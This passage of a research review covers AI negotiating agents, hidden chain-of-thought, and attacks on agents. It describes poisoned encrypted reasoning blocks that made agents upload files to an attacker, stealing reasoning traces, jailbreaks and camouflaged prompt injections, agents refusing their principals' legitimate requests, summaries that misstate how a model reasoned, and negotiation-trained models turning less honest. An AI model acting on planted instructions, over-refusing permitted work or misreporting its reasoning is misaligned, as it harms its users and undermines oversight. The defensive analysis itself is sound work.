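Liu used the script to measure how much such sentences worsen an agent's deals. If an agent reveals its limit, the scripted counterparty offers exactly that and refuses to move. A careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best achievable deal. Adding one sentence that disclosed the limit reduced its average to 0. Forced disclosure lowered two language models' scores by 0.30 and 0.32. This comparison covers only negotiations where the model would otherwise have kept its limit secret and where the two sides reached a deal both with and without the disclosure. Liu deliberately made the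 script harsher than today's models, so these figures are close to a worst case.

Telling an agent to keep secrets only partly prevents leaks. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 200 tasks in which three to seven agents had to agree on a plan, such as how to connect a renewable energy project to the grid. A judge model then read the conversation to see which private facts it could infer. GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of them with no guidance about what was private, and 25.0% when given a list of what to withhold and the penalties for disclosure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 56.0% and 50.7%. Most leaks were hints rather than full disclosures, and GPT-5 with the list fully revealed only 5.0% of the private facts.

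These models date from 2025, and the agents in MAGPIE were trying to cooperate. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested agents against counterparties that pressed them for information. In its 75-item benchmark, PrincipalBench, an agent fails if it leaks, gives in to pressure or refuses its own principal's legitimate requests. On a core set of 36 items, nine of 13 models failed less than 20% of the time. Three others, including GPT-5, failed between 54% and 75% of the time, almost always because they refused legitimate requests. Those three leaked in 3% of conversations, compared with 12% for the nine.

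None of the instructions or training methods that Li and Shi tried produced a model that kept both leaks and refusals low. Li has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes, but Liu's results agree with Li and Shi's. When Liu gave their loyalty instructions to one Qwen model, it disclosed less, but the share of negotiations in which it made a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

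Some of Li and Shi's rules are still sensible. A generic refusal is safer than one that names what the agent is withholding, and public offers should stay strictly inside the private limit. An agent selling a car can also reveal the seller's eagerness without mentioning a number, for instance by saying that she "seems pretty motivated".

The surest way to stop an agent from revealing a price ceiling is to withhold the ceiling from the agent. Liu's agents could accept good offers without asking but needed approval for weaker ones. A company could go further by telling its agent only the first threshold, say $800, and making it ask about anything higher. Each question takes time, and the seller may infer something from a pause just after an offer of $820, so the agent should sometimes pause when it has nothing to ask.

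### Models that waste what they know

Liu made the scripted counterparty harsh because current models often fail to exploit a known limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain against copies of themselves over groceries, with 80 trials for each arrangement of who knew what. The buyer and seller named prices at the same time for up to six rounds and traded at the midpoint once the bid reached the ask.

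In all five models, the less informed side took most of the gain, whereas theory predicts that the side that knows the other's limit will take most of it. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers took 70% of the gain, compared with 52% when both sides knew everything. For the server, a 70% share for the buyer would mean a price of about $720. When only the buyer knew both limits, the seller took 68%.

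The uninformed agents bargained harder because they didn't know when to stop. In about two-thirds of trials, they opened with a price the other side could not profitably accept, compared with 5% to 7% of trials when both sides had full information. The informed agents opened less aggressively and conceded more. They also made misleading claims about their own limits, but this did not win them a better price.

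These results seem to contradict the two-message bargains, in which GPT-5.1 sellers who knew the ceiling took nearly everything. The difference is probably who could make a final offer, since nobody could in the grocery trials. Erdogan and colleagues also tried informing only the seller in two-message bargains. Compared with giving both sides coarse information, this raised the seller's average share for all ten models when the seller went first, but left the seller no better off with nine of them when the buyer did. Knowing the other side's limit helps an agent most when it can make a final offer.

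Today's models make poor use of a disclosed price ceiling, but it would be unwise to disclose one for that reason, because models can be trained to exploit it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to maximise its own profit. When they trained it as a seller that knew both sides' limits, the price rose by 35% or 47% of the total gain from the trade, depending on the training method. In the second case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. The trained sellers were also less honest. Any counterparty with a modest budget could train a model this way.

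Larger developers have faced a similar trade-off. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had contributed to its dishonesty. Claude Opus 4.8, which did not have that training, was more honest but "less able to negotiate good deals".

### Project Deal

The clearest case with real goods and money is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings from each other on their behalf for a week. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. The agents then negotiated on Slack without consulting anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

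In Anthropic's Project Deal, one buyer's agent announced that it had "up to $100" for a bike. A seller's agent asked for about $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. A ruthless seller would have held out for far more after learning the buyer's limit. But this was one deal between colleagues, and Anthropic didn't vary or measure what the agents disclosed, so Project Deal can't show what the announcement cost the buyer.

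Anthropic did vary the models, in parallel markets whose deals were not carried out. On average, a seller represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more for the same item than one represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. A principal whose agent reveals the principal's price ceiling may not notice either, so the company should search its agents' messages for that figure rather than wait for complaints.

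### What a pattern of offers reveals

An agent that never mentions its limit can still reveal it through its offers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent is negotiating a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first. If each later increase is also 40% of the one before, the offers will level off near $3,017, within 1% of Alice's budget. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the insurer has to see the offers.

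Rani's defence adds random noise to each offer, with the aim of achieving *differential privacy*. In this setting, differential privacy means that two similar budgets should produce any given pattern of offers with similar probability. For budgets θ and θ′, and any set of possible offer patterns,

probability under θ ≤ e^ε × probability under θ′ + δ

where δ is a small allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 0.1 means that one budget can make a pattern at most about 11% more likely than the other. With an ε of 5, it could be 148 times more likely.

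The noise is largest in the early rounds and shrinks towards the deadline, so it doesn't disrupt a deal that is nearly done. If the noise pushes an offer above the budget, the software lowers the offer to the budget. In tests based on 3,000 simulated negotiations, Rani used three machine-learning attackers to guess the budget from the offers. A guess counted as correct if it was off by no more than 5% of the range of possible budgets.

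| Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, gradient-boosted trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Correct guesses, random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Correct guesses, neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Final price as a share of the budget | 0.890 | 0.908 |

Always guessing the middle of the range would be right about 10% of the time, so the noisy offers still reveal a lot. The rise in the last row means the buyer pays more, though Rani presents it as a slight improvement. With a ceiling of $1,000, the average gain per negotiation falls from $107 (97.0% × $110) to $83 (90.4% × $92). The noise prevents about 46 correct guesses in every 100 negotiations, so losing $24 per negotiation is worthwhile only if each correct guess would cost the company at least about $52, nearly half of what it gains from a typical deal. The simulated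 counterparties never used their guesses to raise the price, so the tests don't show whether secrecy is worth that much.

The tests also favour the defence in other ways. The data are synthetic, and the undefended agent is an easy target because its formula raises the offer to the full budget by the last round. A competent negotiator would try to stop sooner. The three attackers had learned only from undefended negotiations, so they had never seen the noise. Rani also tried one attacker that adapted to the noise, and it did only slightly better than the neural network, at 34.1%. That result is encouraging, but a counterparty with money at stake would try more than one adaptive attack.

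The budget is most exposed in the final round, when the planned offer equals it. Half the time, the noise would push the offer above the budget, so the software cuts it back to exactly the budget. Rani acknowledges that this clipping can reveal the budget. The rest of the time, the offer is usually only slightly below the budget, because little noise remains. If the noise and the 5% margin use the same scale, as they appear to, an attacker who guessed that the budget equals the last offer would be right about 84% of the time in talks that reached the final round.

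The mathematical guarantee does not fill the gap. Rani's proof assumes that the software clips offers at a public figure, but the experiments clipped them at the private budget. Under the paper's settings, the last round alone adds 20 to ε, which would allow an offer to be about 485 million times more likely under one budget than under another. Rani concedes that the total ε may be large and relies on the measured attacks instead.

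Clipping at a public figure would be an improvement, and Rani recommends it. A company could also base its offers on something other than its ceiling, such as recent prices for similar servers, and use the ceiling only to decide when to walk away. The agent's reply times also need checking, because they could reveal the ceiling and the noise changes only the prices. Randomness protects a company less when it negotiates often with the same supplier, because the supplier can average out the noise.

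### Choosing how much to disclose

The company should start from silence and move to another option only if it fixes a specific problem in the negotiation.

| Option | When to choose it | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A deal is likely anyway, or the seller can make a final offer | The agent's messages and offers don't reveal the ceiling |
| Coarse signal | Talks may fail because one side doubts that a deal exists or expects too much | A verifier confirms the signal and answers only once |
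| Mediator | The deal has many terms, and good combinations are hard to find | Both sides trust the mediator with exact values and can reject its proposal |
| Full disclosure | The gap between cost and ceiling is thin, or the figure is a binding cap that helps the company | The seller can't use the figure to take nearly all of the gain |

The company can compare its options by multiplying the chance of a deal by what it would gain from one. If silence gives an 80% chance of buying the server at $800, a gain of $200, then silence is worth $160. If a verifier's confirmation raised the chance to 95% without changing the price, that option would be worth $190, so the company should pay up to $30 for the confirmation. Full disclosure to a seller who can make a final offer is worth about $1, even if it makes the deal certain.

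The answer changes if the company's ceiling is only $620. The two sides then have $20 to share, and silent agents may never find a price that works. If they reach a deal 30% of the time and split the gain evenly, silence is worth $3 to the company on average. If disclosure raised the chance of a deal to 95%, it would be worth $4.75 on average, even if the seller took three-quarters of the gain.

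## Hiding a model's reasoning from users while monitors read it

The company can decide what its agent tells a seller, but if it rents the model that runs the agent, the provider decides who reads the agent's raw reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give customers a summary or nothing, while the providers' own monitors can read the original. The company's compliance officer, who also oversees the agent, therefore can't read its raw reasoning.

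### OpenAI's decision in 2024

OpenAI announced o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it explained why customers would see a summary of the model's chain of thought instead of the original. OpenAI wanted the option of monitoring the reasoning, such as for signs that a model was manipulating its user. Monitoring works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI decided not to train the reasoning to follow its policies or please customers. It didn't want customers to see reasoning that lacked this training, and it also cited user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding it.

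The safety and commercial reasons for hiding a model's reasoning lead to different policies. A provider worried only about unpolished text could let a compliance officer read it with a warning, but one worried about competitors can't, because any customer might be a competitor.

OpenAI accepted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and trained the model to repeat useful ideas in its answers to partly make up for them. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he found it frustrating that customers paid for reasoning they could not see. Anthropic's customers still pay for reasoning they cannot see, even when they receive no summary of it.

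Hiding the reasoning from users gives developers one less reason to polish it, but they can still train on it by mistake. OpenAI discovered that automated graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for recent models, and Anthropic had made the same mistake. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which offered evidence that the error had not made the models harder to monitor.

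### What customers can see now

Research papers disagree about which models return raw reasoning, partly because providers changed their policies between models. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models returned a summary. In 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told Claude 4 customers who needed the full text to contact the company. Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, and none of the display settings it describes returns the raw text.

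Anyone who runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, can read its raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass that text on to users, and says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer it for now. A paper that tests gpt-oss and one that tests GPT-5.6 can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "OpenAI's models".

| Provider | What the customer can see | Where the full reasoning goes | What the provider's monitors can read |
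|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary on request | OpenAI's servers, or the customer in encrypted form | Raw reasoning, in tests and as a safeguard |
| Anthropic | Nothing by default on newer models; a summary on request | The customer, in encrypted form | Raw reasoning, at least in tests |
| Google | Only the answer by default; a summary on request | Google's servers, or the customer in encrypted form | Raw reasoning, at least in tests |

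The Google entry comes from Google's *Gemini thinking*, which lists models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the policy for the older o3 and o4-mini and gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 still returned its reasoning in encrypted form in July 2026.

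OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists the monitoring of agents' reasoning as one of the company's safeguards. Davies and Bearman's audit found that all three developers test how much this monitoring helps. The tests don't show how much of a customer's traffic anyone monitors this way.

### Reasoning as training material

A rival that can read a model's reasoning can train its own model to imitate the steps, whereas a final answer shows only the conclusion.

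Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, measured how well hiding a model's reasoning keeps others from training on it. They told open-weight Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning private, then used prompts alone to get them to reveal it. They trained a smaller student model on the elicited reasoning and tested it on maths and coding problems. The student gained 96.7% of the benefit of training on the true traces. The elicited reasoning was 1.25 times as useful as summaries and 2.09 times as useful as answers alone. By those ratios, summaries gave about 77% of the full benefit and answers about 46%, so a provider that offers summaries to honest auditors is already giving rivals much of that benefit.

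The elicited text was far from an exact copy of the model's hidden reasoning. In a test on 500 problems, their wording overlapped by 0.48 on a scale where 1 means identical. A rival can still use the text if it works well for training, but the difference matters to an auditor because a plausible reconstruction may leave out the one crucial step.

Lu and colleagues didn't try this on commercial models, whose terms forbid it, so the 96.7% comes from models without the filters that providers now use. But a rival may not need to extract the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning from its answers and summaries. A student model trained on the reconstructions scored 76.0% on a maths test, compared with 68.4% for one trained on answers alone.

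Providers say rivals are trying to copy their models on a large scale. Lu and colleagues cite reports of such attempts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including campaigns to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts, and argues that the copies can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but fake accounts do make it hard to tell whether a user is a rival or a compliance officer.

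Panfilov and colleagues also looked for signs of copying. They gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on 30 exam questions and let Kimi write the rest. Kimi's visible answers then shared more wording with Claude's on 29 of the questions. The average overlap on science and maths questions rose from 0.160 to 0.305, while it barely changed for Inkling, a comparison model. Kimi may have learned from Claude's reasoning, but the researchers don't conclude this because their test can't establish what Kimi's developers trained it on.

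### Encrypted reasoning blocks

An agent often has to stop in the middle of a task, for example to look up a price, and then continue from where it left off. Its provider could store the reasoning in the meantime. All three providers also let the customer hold it in encrypted form, and for Anthropic this is the standard arrangement. For the company's 200-unit swap, it works like this:

1. The company's software sends the task to the model.
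2. The model reasons about the swap and asks for the latest price. The provider encrypts the reasoning and returns it as a block, along with the request for the price.
3. The company's software looks up the price and sends it to the provider with the whole conversation, including the block.
4. The provider decrypts the block, and the model continues from its earlier reasoning.

Google's *Thought signatures* compares the block to a "save state". Without it, the model would lose the reasoning that led it to request the price. Some requests to Gemini 3 models fail if the block is missing.

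The block also carries an authentication tag, a code that lets the provider check that nobody has changed the contents. The company therefore holds a complete record of its agent's reasoning but cannot read or alter it.

### A valid block in the wrong hands

The tag proved that a block was genuine, but it didn't tie the block to the conversation, customer or model that had produced it. Providers also appeared to use a single key for everyone. The cryptographer Matthew Green found that blocks worked outside their original context and reported this to providers in May 2026. By his account, they did not acknowledge "any security implications arising from side channels or replay attacks".

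Panfilov and colleagues then showed that, in July, blocks generally worked in other sessions, in other users' accounts and with other models from the same provider. But among the Claude models tested, only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's blocks, and OpenAI's older models could not use blocks from newer ones.

Because a model has to read a block to use it, the reasoning of a provider's best-protected model was only as safe as the least protected model that could read the same block. The researchers recovered hidden reasoning from all three providers. On 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the length the providers had billed for, which suggests that most of it was genuine, though nobody outside the providers can check every word without the originals.

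Recovering 10,000 long traces would have cost about $720. Someone who found the blocks in public files wouldn't have had to pay for the original answers, and the provider might have seen nothing unusual in its traffic to the stronger model.

Developers often publish records of their agents' sessions. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. Sensitive data appeared in 0.3% of the blocks but 4.9% of the sessions, because each session held many blocks.

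Much of the personal data belonged to invented people in benchmark tasks. In genuine sessions, only 64 of the 704 sensitive items (9%) were missing from the visible conversation. Anyone could have read the rest without decrypting anything, but even a careful publisher had no way to find the 64 missing items.

Some leaks arose from attempts to prevent them. When users asked an agent to clean up a session before sharing it, the agent reread the history and repeated the secrets it was meant to remove in its hidden reasoning. It removed them from the visible text, but they remained in the reasoning block.

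The reasoning can also contain harmful material that the model keeps out of its answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its reasoning discussed the weaknesses that thieves exploit. This is only one example, but it results from developers' deliberate choice not to train the reasoning to look harmless. Someone then has to keep that reasoning from people who would misuse it, which is the best safety argument for hiding it.

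### Instructions that customers cannot see

An attacker could also use a block to plant instructions. Suppose the company continues a session that someone else has published, to avoid repeating expensive work. If the session contains a poisoned block, the agent may treat the attacker's instructions as its own earlier reasoning. The compliance officer can't see those instructions, because only the conversation is visible.

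Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this twice. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a script that edited a presentation, as the user had asked, but also uploaded the file to an attacker's server. In a longer research task, Claude Opus 4.7 uploaded its notes after every change. The researchers didn't measure how often such attacks succeed, so the demonstrations show only that the attacks were possible.

A provider that decrypts the block can check it for such instructions, but the encryption hid the attacker's plan from the customer's monitor, which most needed to read it.

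### Repairs

Panfilov and colleagues propose several repairs, each with a cost:

- **Keep the reasoning on the server.** The customer would hold only a random reference number. This leaves nothing to decrypt, but the provider has to store far more data.
- **Tie each block to an account.** The provider would compare the account in the block with the one making the request. This is cheap and stops strangers from using a published block.
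- **Tie each block to its conversation.** This makes a single stolen block much less useful, but it can interfere with editing or shortening a long conversation.
- **Retire the old keys.** This makes every block already published unreadable, and also prevents customers from resuming old sessions that rely on them.

To tie blocks to a conversation, the researchers suggest a chain of digital fingerprints. If H is the function that computes a fingerprint, the provider would attach this value to each new block:

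H(user, session, H(previous reasoning, salt₂), salt₁)

The salts are extra values that make the fingerprints harder to guess. If someone moves the block to another session, or puts a different block before it, the provider gets a different fingerprint and rejects the request. Linking each block only to the one before it makes it easier for customers to branch a conversation or drop old parts of it. But an attacker with the entire conversation can still replay it in order.

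No scheme of this kind can fully hide the reasoning from someone who can legitimately use the block. The model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue, and a user may find a way to make it repeat what it has read. Providers can train models to refuse, but this is a much weaker guarantee than encryption.

All three providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers could not repeat their attacks afterwards. Anthropic has published details of its changes. Its API, the interface customers' software uses to reach the model, now checks whether anyone has altered the conversation before a block. The check applies to all accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since August 31, 2026 for Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. Anthropic has also stopped its less capable models from reading blocks from its most capable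 ones.

With Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, one account can no longer use another's reasoning blocks unless the accounts are linked. Opus 5.5 is not on that list, so customers who publish its blocks can't rely on this restriction. The developer guide *Preserved thinking* advises customers who delete a secret from a conversation to also remove every later reasoning block. The agent then works without that reasoning, which may cost money but is safer than guessing what the blocks contain.

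Storage may now be a smaller obstacle to the server-side repair. Anthropic's *Release notes* list 30-day data retention as a requirement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so the company already keeps data from those models. Retrieving the reasoning for every request would still be harder than storing it for a month. Google already offers to keep the reasoning blocks on its servers.

A provider could also delete the reasoning after each turn. This would leave no stored text to steal, but also no record for an investigator. METR relied on such records for its account of what the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were trying to do.

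### Whether hiding the reasoning stops jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it should refuse. An attacker who can read why a model refused might be able to answer its objections in the next attempt. *AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two models that are now old, OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by comparing automated attacks that could use the model's visible reasoning with attacks that could not.

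| Set of harmful requests | o4-mini, reasoning visible | o4-mini, reasoning hidden | Claude 3.7, reasoning visible | Claude 3.7, reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (50) | 100% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| StrongReject (54) | 96.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| HarmBench (50) | 100% | 96% | 92% | 86% |

Hiding the reasoning lowered attackers' success rate by between 1.9 and 6 percentage points. Across all 154 requests, attackers had five fewer successes against o4-mini and seven fewer against Claude. Chance could account for some of the difference, although the success rate fell in all six comparisons. Attackers also needed slightly more attempts, for example an average of 1.98 instead of 1.76 against Claude on HarmBench.

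The two models probably didn't reveal the same thing, because Claude 3.7 returned its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI showed only a summary of o4-mini's. The o4-mini result is therefore best read as the effect of hiding a summary.

These attacks also succeeded so often that visible reasoning could have raised their success rate only a little. If a model resists most attacks, seeing why it refused each attempt could help attackers more. The results don't support treating hidden reasoning as a main defence against jailbreaks, but they can't show whether hiding it would protect the models of late 2026.

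### Auditing an agent from summaries

Much of the burden of this secrecy falls on the company's compliance officer. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, Patrick McCanna describes opening the logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer. He expected to find reasoning but found a 600-character signature and no text. An officer investigating a bad swap would find the same thing.

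Summaries restore some of the information the officer has lost. For the 200-unit swap, a summary might show that the agent compared two exchanges, chose the cheaper one and took the supplier's address from an email. That could be enough to show the officer that the email was fake. Anthropic's newer models can also write short progress updates between steps, which give the officer a chance to interrupt. They write fewer updates during long chains of steps and at higher effort settings, when the officer would probably want more.

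But a summary can make reasoning look more orderly than it was. Panfilov and colleagues compared Anthropic's summary of Opus 4.8's work on a competition maths problem with the reasoning they recovered. The summary described a methodical derivation, but in the recovered text the model recognised the problem, stated the correct answer, and only then tried to work it out. An officer who read the summary would have believed the model had solved the problem from scratch.

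The researchers report a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries but give no rate. They also found that some of GPT-5's hidden reasoning was in clipped shorthand that was hard to follow. A fluent summary would hide this difficulty, which is a warning sign. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, so an error may come from the summariser rather than the agent.

Sometimes there is no summary to read. Google's summaries may be empty when a task needs little reasoning. A reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes missing summaries as expected for o3 in some cases, particularly when the model has access to tools. Agents nearly always have tools. The same reply mentions an improved system for GPT-5 models, so this may be less of a problem now.

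The company can measure the value of the summaries by running the test it would have run on the raw reasoning. Suppose a monitor catches 40% of harmful swaps when it reads only the actions and 50% when it also reads the summaries. If there are two harmful swaps a month at $30,000 each, and an officer stops 80% of those caught, the summaries are worth 2 × 0.10 × 0.8 × $30,000, or $4,800 a month. Raw reasoning was worth $16,800 in the earlier example, but the company can't measure that figure on a hosted model. With 200 test cases, a ten-point uplift would be barely distinguishable from zero.

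Panfilov and colleagues argue that, commercial concerns aside, showing users the raw reasoning would be better for safety because many more people could look for problems. They suggest that providers consider disabling encryption for older models. Rivals would gain less from seeing those models' reasoning than from seeing that of the newest ones, and customers could learn how their agents tend to go wrong. Harmful material in the reasoning would still be a problem, so a provider would have to check what an old model's reasoning reveals before making it visible.

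Until then, a company that rents its model should have the agent record the facts behind each swap, such as the supplier's invoice, the exchange's quote and the source of the payment address. The officer can check those against other records without knowing how the model reasoned. The company should not ask the agent to copy out its hidden reasoning, because Anthropic's newest models may refuse. If the officer needs the raw reasoning for the largest payments, the company can negotiate access with the provider or run an open-weight model for those payments alone. If it runs its own model, the company would be responsible for keeping the reasoning from front-runners and dealers, and for cleaning the logs before anyone shares them.

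## Checking whether a known plan helps prompt injection

Attackers can plant instructions for an agent in encrypted reasoning blocks, but most will find it easier to put them in a web page, a review or an email. They have to guess what the agent will read and what might sway it, and a published plan removes some of that guesswork. Researchers have measured only part of this advantage.

### What an injector has to guess

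Suppose the company also has an agent that books travel. An employee needs a hotel in Lisbon for a two-day conference. The agent reads listings on hotel websites, picks a hotel, books it and emails the details to the employee. A dishonest hotel owner wants the booking and controls the text of one listing.

| Published detail | For the Lisbon trip | What the owner no longer has to guess |
|---|---|---|
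| Sources | Listings on two named websites | Where to plant the text |
| Tools | Search, book, send email | Which actions are possible |
| Task | Two nights near a conference venue | Which subjects will seem relevant |
| Next step | Compare distances, then book | What would look like a natural continuation |
| Reasons | Choose the nearest hotel rated above 8 | Which fact to falsify |
| Timing | Tuesday at 10:00 | When to post the text, and when to remove it |

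An injection has to reach the agent before it can influence it, so

chance of success = chance the agent reads the text × chance it acts on the text

If the agent reads two of 20 possible websites and the owner can list on only one, the owner has a one in ten chance of choosing a site the agent reads. An owner who has seen a plan that names the sites can always choose one of them. This makes the owner's overall chance of success ten times higher, even though the agent is no easier to fool.

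Knowing the order of the steps can also help an attacker. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed attack using a misleading tool description lost most of its effect in the later rounds of a 20-round task. An attacker generally can't know in advance which round will matter. But Zhou and colleagues also developed an attack meant to work in any round, so a skilled attacker may not need to know the order.

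### Attackers with and without the task

No experiment appears to have cleanly compared attackers who have an agent's plan with attackers who don't. The closest is in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), which used 80 pairings of an ordinary task with a harmful goal, spread across simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. An AI model wrote injections and revised them based on the target agent's responses.

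In half of the comparison, the attacker knew the exact task and details such as file names. In the other half, it had to write a general attack using 18 sample pairings. The researchers repeated the search for an injection four times and tried each resulting injection six times.

| Attacker | Target | Success, exact task known | Success, exact task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% |
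| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Knowing the task gave the stronger attacker no advantage, but it made the weaker one about three times as successful against Qwen3-4B and seven times as successful against GPT-5. Knowing the plan seems to make up for a lack of skill, so the advantage may shrink as capable models get cheaper. Both target models are now old, and newer ones could respond differently.

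The experiment leaves out much of what a published plan would reveal. Both attackers knew the agent's tools and saw its responses. Some of the sample tasks also appeared in the final test, so even the attacker without the exact task knew something about the tasks. And Hofer and colleagues always put the injection where the agent would read it, whereas the hotel owner would first have to get the agent to read it. If a published plan raised the chance of reaching the agent from 10% to 100%, success against GPT-5 would rise from about 0.5% to 4.5%, even though the two attackers did almost equally well in the table.

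The general attack also never worked on GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which the samples had left out. This suggests that learning what kind of work an agent does could matter more than learning the exact task, though travel tasks may have been harder to attack.

Injections that claimed authority over the agent often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. Those that succeeded against GPT-5 made the harmful action look like part of the user's task, such as a step the agent had to complete before it could create a calendar event. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes matched cases with the same contrast, but cautions that they don't show that tying an attack to the task is enough in general.

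*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng et al., 2026) includes 320 test cases built around this kind of camouflage. In one, a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill that contains a false request for an additional payment. Without the paper's defence, 28.8% of the attacks succeeded. That figure doesn't show how much knowing the task helped the attacker. Measuring that would require trying generic injections on the same cases.

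Camouflaged injections don't evade every detector. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), one detector caught 87% of injections related to the user's task, while a general-purpose model acting as a judge caught 1%. The judge had instructions not to flag ordinary requests between people, which may explain part of the gap. Injections unrelated to the task were the hardest for most detectors to catch.

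There is even less evidence on whether seeing an agent's reasoning helps attackers. OpenAI has not published a comparison of its automated attacker with and without the reasoning, and hiding the reasoning made little difference in Liang and colleagues' older jailbreak tests. Attackers may gain much more from seeing how an agent responds. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, and fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker had up to 64 attempts and could revise the injection based on the agent's responses, the success rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. A company that keeps its agent's plan secret but lets strangers test the agent repeatedly may therefore be protecting the information that is less useful to attackers.

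### Telling websites that an agent is visiting

A web agent can identify itself by sending a name such as ChatGPT-User with every request. Honest sites can then limit its traffic, charge it or complain to its operator, and an auditor can match a site's records with the agent's. A hostile site can recognize the agent by the same name and serve it a page that people never see, which is known as cloaking.

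Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated cloaking on a test site that showed people ordinary software documentation but showed agents a page telling them to authenticate with a secret stored on the user's computer. The attack worked on a coding agent with all three models that Zychlinski tried: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cloaking helps the attacker because a user who visits the site to check will find nothing wrong. Nothing in this test suggests that it also made the agents easier to fool.

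Cloaking seems to be rare on popular websites. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 4,705 of them in October 2026, both as an ordinary browser and as an otherwise identical visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User. The supposed agent got the same page on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Most alterations had innocent explanations. The researchers found only four sites with text for AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. One was a major news publisher that gave AI visitors a bank's sponsored material. These counts can't show how common hostile cloaking is, because a site built to attack agents probably wouldn't be popular.

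The refusals are a more common problem, and they mostly affect agents that can't prove who they are. Anthropic's own web fetcher, which sites can verify by its network address, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. On the university network, pretending to be a browser worked for 61% of the requests that sites had refused under AI names, so an honest agent without a verifiable identity has a reason to stop identifying itself.

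Zychlinski recommends that agents disguise themselves to avoid cloaking. Disguises would make honest sites' records less useful, and a determined attacker could still recognise many agents from their software, network address or behaviour. The company would do better to give its agent an identity that sites can verify but reveals nothing about the task. Before an important booking, the company could fetch the page again as an ordinary browser and compare the two copies. Pages also change for innocent reasons, so a simple comparison wrongly flagged 7.2% of sites in the study. Chen and colleagues reduced this to about 1% by fetching each page several times as a browser to learn how much it normally varies. For a hotel, the company could compare only the price, address and cancellation terms.

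### Fixing the plan before reading anything untrusted

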